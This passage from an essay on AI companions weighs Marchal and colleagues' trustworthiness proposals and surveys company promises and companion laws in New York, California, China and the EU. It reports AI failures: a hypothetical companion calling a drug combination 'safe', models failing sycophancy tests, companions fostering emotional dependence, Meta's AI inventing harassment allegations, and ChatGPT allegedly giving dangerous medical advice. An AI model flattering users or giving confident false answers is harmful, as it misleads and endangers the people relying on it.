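Marchal and colleagues work at Google, so their proposals would bind their own employer. They discuss "epistemic AI agents", meaning systems that pursue goals such as gaining knowledge without sustained human input and that shape what other people know. They list companions among the roles such agents could fill, because companions may influence how people understand their lives and justify their actions. Leo is much less autonomous than this, but most of the proposals would suit it too. A trustworthy agent, on their account, has three properties:

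- **Demonstrable competence.** Before wide release, it should reach agreed levels of competence in each subject, for instance in tests that experts supervise. It should also distinguish established facts from inference, opinion and speculation.
- **Falsifiability.** It should set out its evidence and reasoning so that others can show where it is wrong, and state the conditions under which its conclusion would no longer hold.
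- **Epistemic virtue.** It should be truthful, honest about the limits of its knowledge and ready to revise its views. Marchal and colleagues judge this by behaviour, whatever the system's inner states.

Falsifiability would have helped Ana most. If Leo had given the conditions that would make "safe" false, it would have had to mention weak kidneys and water tablets. But Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that current models' explanations often don't reflect how the models reached their answers, and that users may ignore a complex explanation or trust an answer more just because it comes with an explanation.

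Other proposals concern the institutions around the system. The public would help decide how much error is acceptable in fields such as medicine, and there would be public logs of significant model updates and retractions of false outputs. With such a log, Ana would know when to discount her earlier checks. Agents would also carry secure credentials that could identify their developer and model version. Ana could then tell whose product she was using, but as Marchal and colleagues say of such tools, the credentials can't show that it is trustworthy.

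### Objections

Respect for a user's choice counts in favour of sharing the evidence, because choosing comfort over accuracy excuses the maker only if she knows what she is giving up. Some people would say that adults may make this choice without such disclosure, since nobody makes astrologers publish their error rates. Marchal and colleagues take the risk of paternalism seriously and suggest a marketplace in which users pick models with different priorities, with clear labels and independent tests to show what each is like. A user may also want comfort on some subjects only. Ana might like to hear that she was right to leave her job but want accurate answers about her tablets.

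Disclosure could also spoil the attachment that some users value, and some lawmakers intend it to. In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, New York Assemblymember Alex Bores explains that reminding users they are talking to an AI interrupts the process by which some of them become attached. But information about reliability can be far less intrusive than such reminders. The maker could publish test results on a page that Ana reads once, and have Leo add a specific caution only when she asks about medicines.

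The objection is harder to answer if her comfort depends on a false belief, for example that Leo cares about her. Correcting the belief would hurt her. But if the maker wrote the character that led her to believe it, the fact that she enjoys believing it is a poor excuse for not correcting it.

Human friends seem to have only a modest version of these duties. Maya should say so if she is only guessing about ibuprofen, but she doesn't have to test herself on drug interactions or publish her score. She owes less than a company because she has no test results to withhold, earns nothing from Ana's reliance and is advising one person. If one in a thousand of a companion's million users asks about ibuprofen and blood-pressure tablets in a given week, the same mistake could reach a thousand people. People would also expect more of Maya if she opened a paid advice line for that many callers.

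### What makers promise

The leading laboratories have publicly accepted much of this. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to be truthful and calibrated, rules out even white lies, and tells it not to flatter users or foster reliance they wouldn't endorse on reflection. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI instructs its models to express uncertainty, avoid sycophancy, and not encourage isolation or emotional reliance.

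In Simion and Kelp's terms, these documents describe design functions, so they are evidence of what the companies intend and only weak evidence of how the models behave. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both failed at least a quarter of the sycophancy tests in *FIGS*. A companion's maker can also add its own instructions.

Companion firms have tended to promise less. In late 2024, Character.AI began telling users, in a notice beside its chats, to treat everything a character says as fiction and not to rely on it as fact or advice. In its terms, Replika presents its app as a way to improve users' mood and emotional wellbeing, but denies that it provides medical care or mental health services. Character.AI's notice is little help to a user who stops role-playing to ask about her medication, and neither firm's wording indicates how often the answers are wrong.

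### What the law requires

A law could require makers to tell users that they are talking to an AI, that the AI can be wrong, or how often it is wrong and about what. The main laws on companions require only the first. The wording in the table below follows the New York State Senate's *Section 1702* (2025) and LegiScan's *CA SB243*, with dates from LexBlog. The entries for Europe and China are based on summaries by two law firms, Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) and Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

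| Law | In force since | What makers must tell users | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | 5 November 2025 | They are not communicating with a human | At the start (once a day is enough) and every three hours |
| California's SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | The companion is artificial and not human | If a reasonable person would otherwise be misled |
| China's Interim Measures | 15 July 2026 | They are dealing with an AI, not a person | In general, with pop-up reminders for users who seem too dependent |
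| Article 50 of the EU AI Act | 2 August 2026 | They are dealing with an AI | When they interact with it directly, unless this is obvious |

None of these laws requires a maker to tell users how reliable its companion is. The EU Act requires makers of "high-risk" systems to state accuracy levels in the instructions for use, but an ordinary companion probably would not count as high-risk. According to Ropes & Gray, lawmakers have also postponed most of the high-risk rules to December 2027.

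China's Measures go furthest on flattery and dependence. They prohibit providers from catering to users excessively, making them emotionally dependent and damaging their real relationships. They also prohibit designing a service to replace social life or control users' psychology. Providers must let users copy their chat history, which would help someone like Ana check what she said in March. Before launch, providers must assess matters such as training data, emergency procedures and the protection of minors, but the list doesn't include the accuracy of answers.

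The Measures exclude services that don't involve continuing emotional interaction, such as question-answering tools, so they may not cover a general assistant that someone treats as a friend. The fines are also small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), though regulators can order a provider to stop the service. Breaking the EU's transparency rules can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to CMS.

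The American laws concentrate on crises and children. New York and California require companion operators to have procedures for users who express thoughts of suicide. An earlier version of California's bill also required regular outside audits (California State Assembly analysis), but legislators replaced these with self-reporting. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that California adopted independent audits in September 2026, in a separate law on chatbots' risks to children. New York's new law prohibits a dozen "unsafe" companion features for users under 18, starting on 1 January 2027.

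New York's legislature almost unanimously passed a bill that would have required generative AI systems to display a notice that their outputs may be inaccurate, but Governor Hochul vetoed it. Campbell (2026) reports in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* that the two sponsors introduced the bill after Meta's AI invented sexual harassment allegations against several state lawmakers, including both sponsors. A lawyer quoted in Pluribus News' *N.Y. lawmakers pass chatbot disclosure requirement* thought it would probably be the first such law in the country.

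Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed the bill on 20 November 2026. She objected that it covered artistic and expressive content that isn't meant to be factual, and so might violate free-speech protections. Trade groups representing OpenAI and Meta had lobbied against it. ChatGPT already displays a notice that it can make mistakes, while Grok's maker puts the warning in its terms. Even if Hochul had signed the bill, users would have learned only that an AI can be wrong, which is true of every source.

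Ordinary consumer law may do more. Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that the states are suing under their existing consumer protection laws, and that Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI responded that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. If the states win, courts may hold that makers must not mislead users about how safe or reliable a chatbot is. Such a ruling still wouldn't require makers to tell users how reliable it is.

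Legal requirements may also affect what users are entitled to believe. Simion argues that people have a default right to trust someone to do what a norm in force requires, provided they have no reason for doubt. On that view, where one of these laws applies, Ana needs no further evidence to trust Leo's maker to tell her that Leo is an AI. She has no such legal basis for trusting the maker to warn her that Leo is often wrong about medicines.
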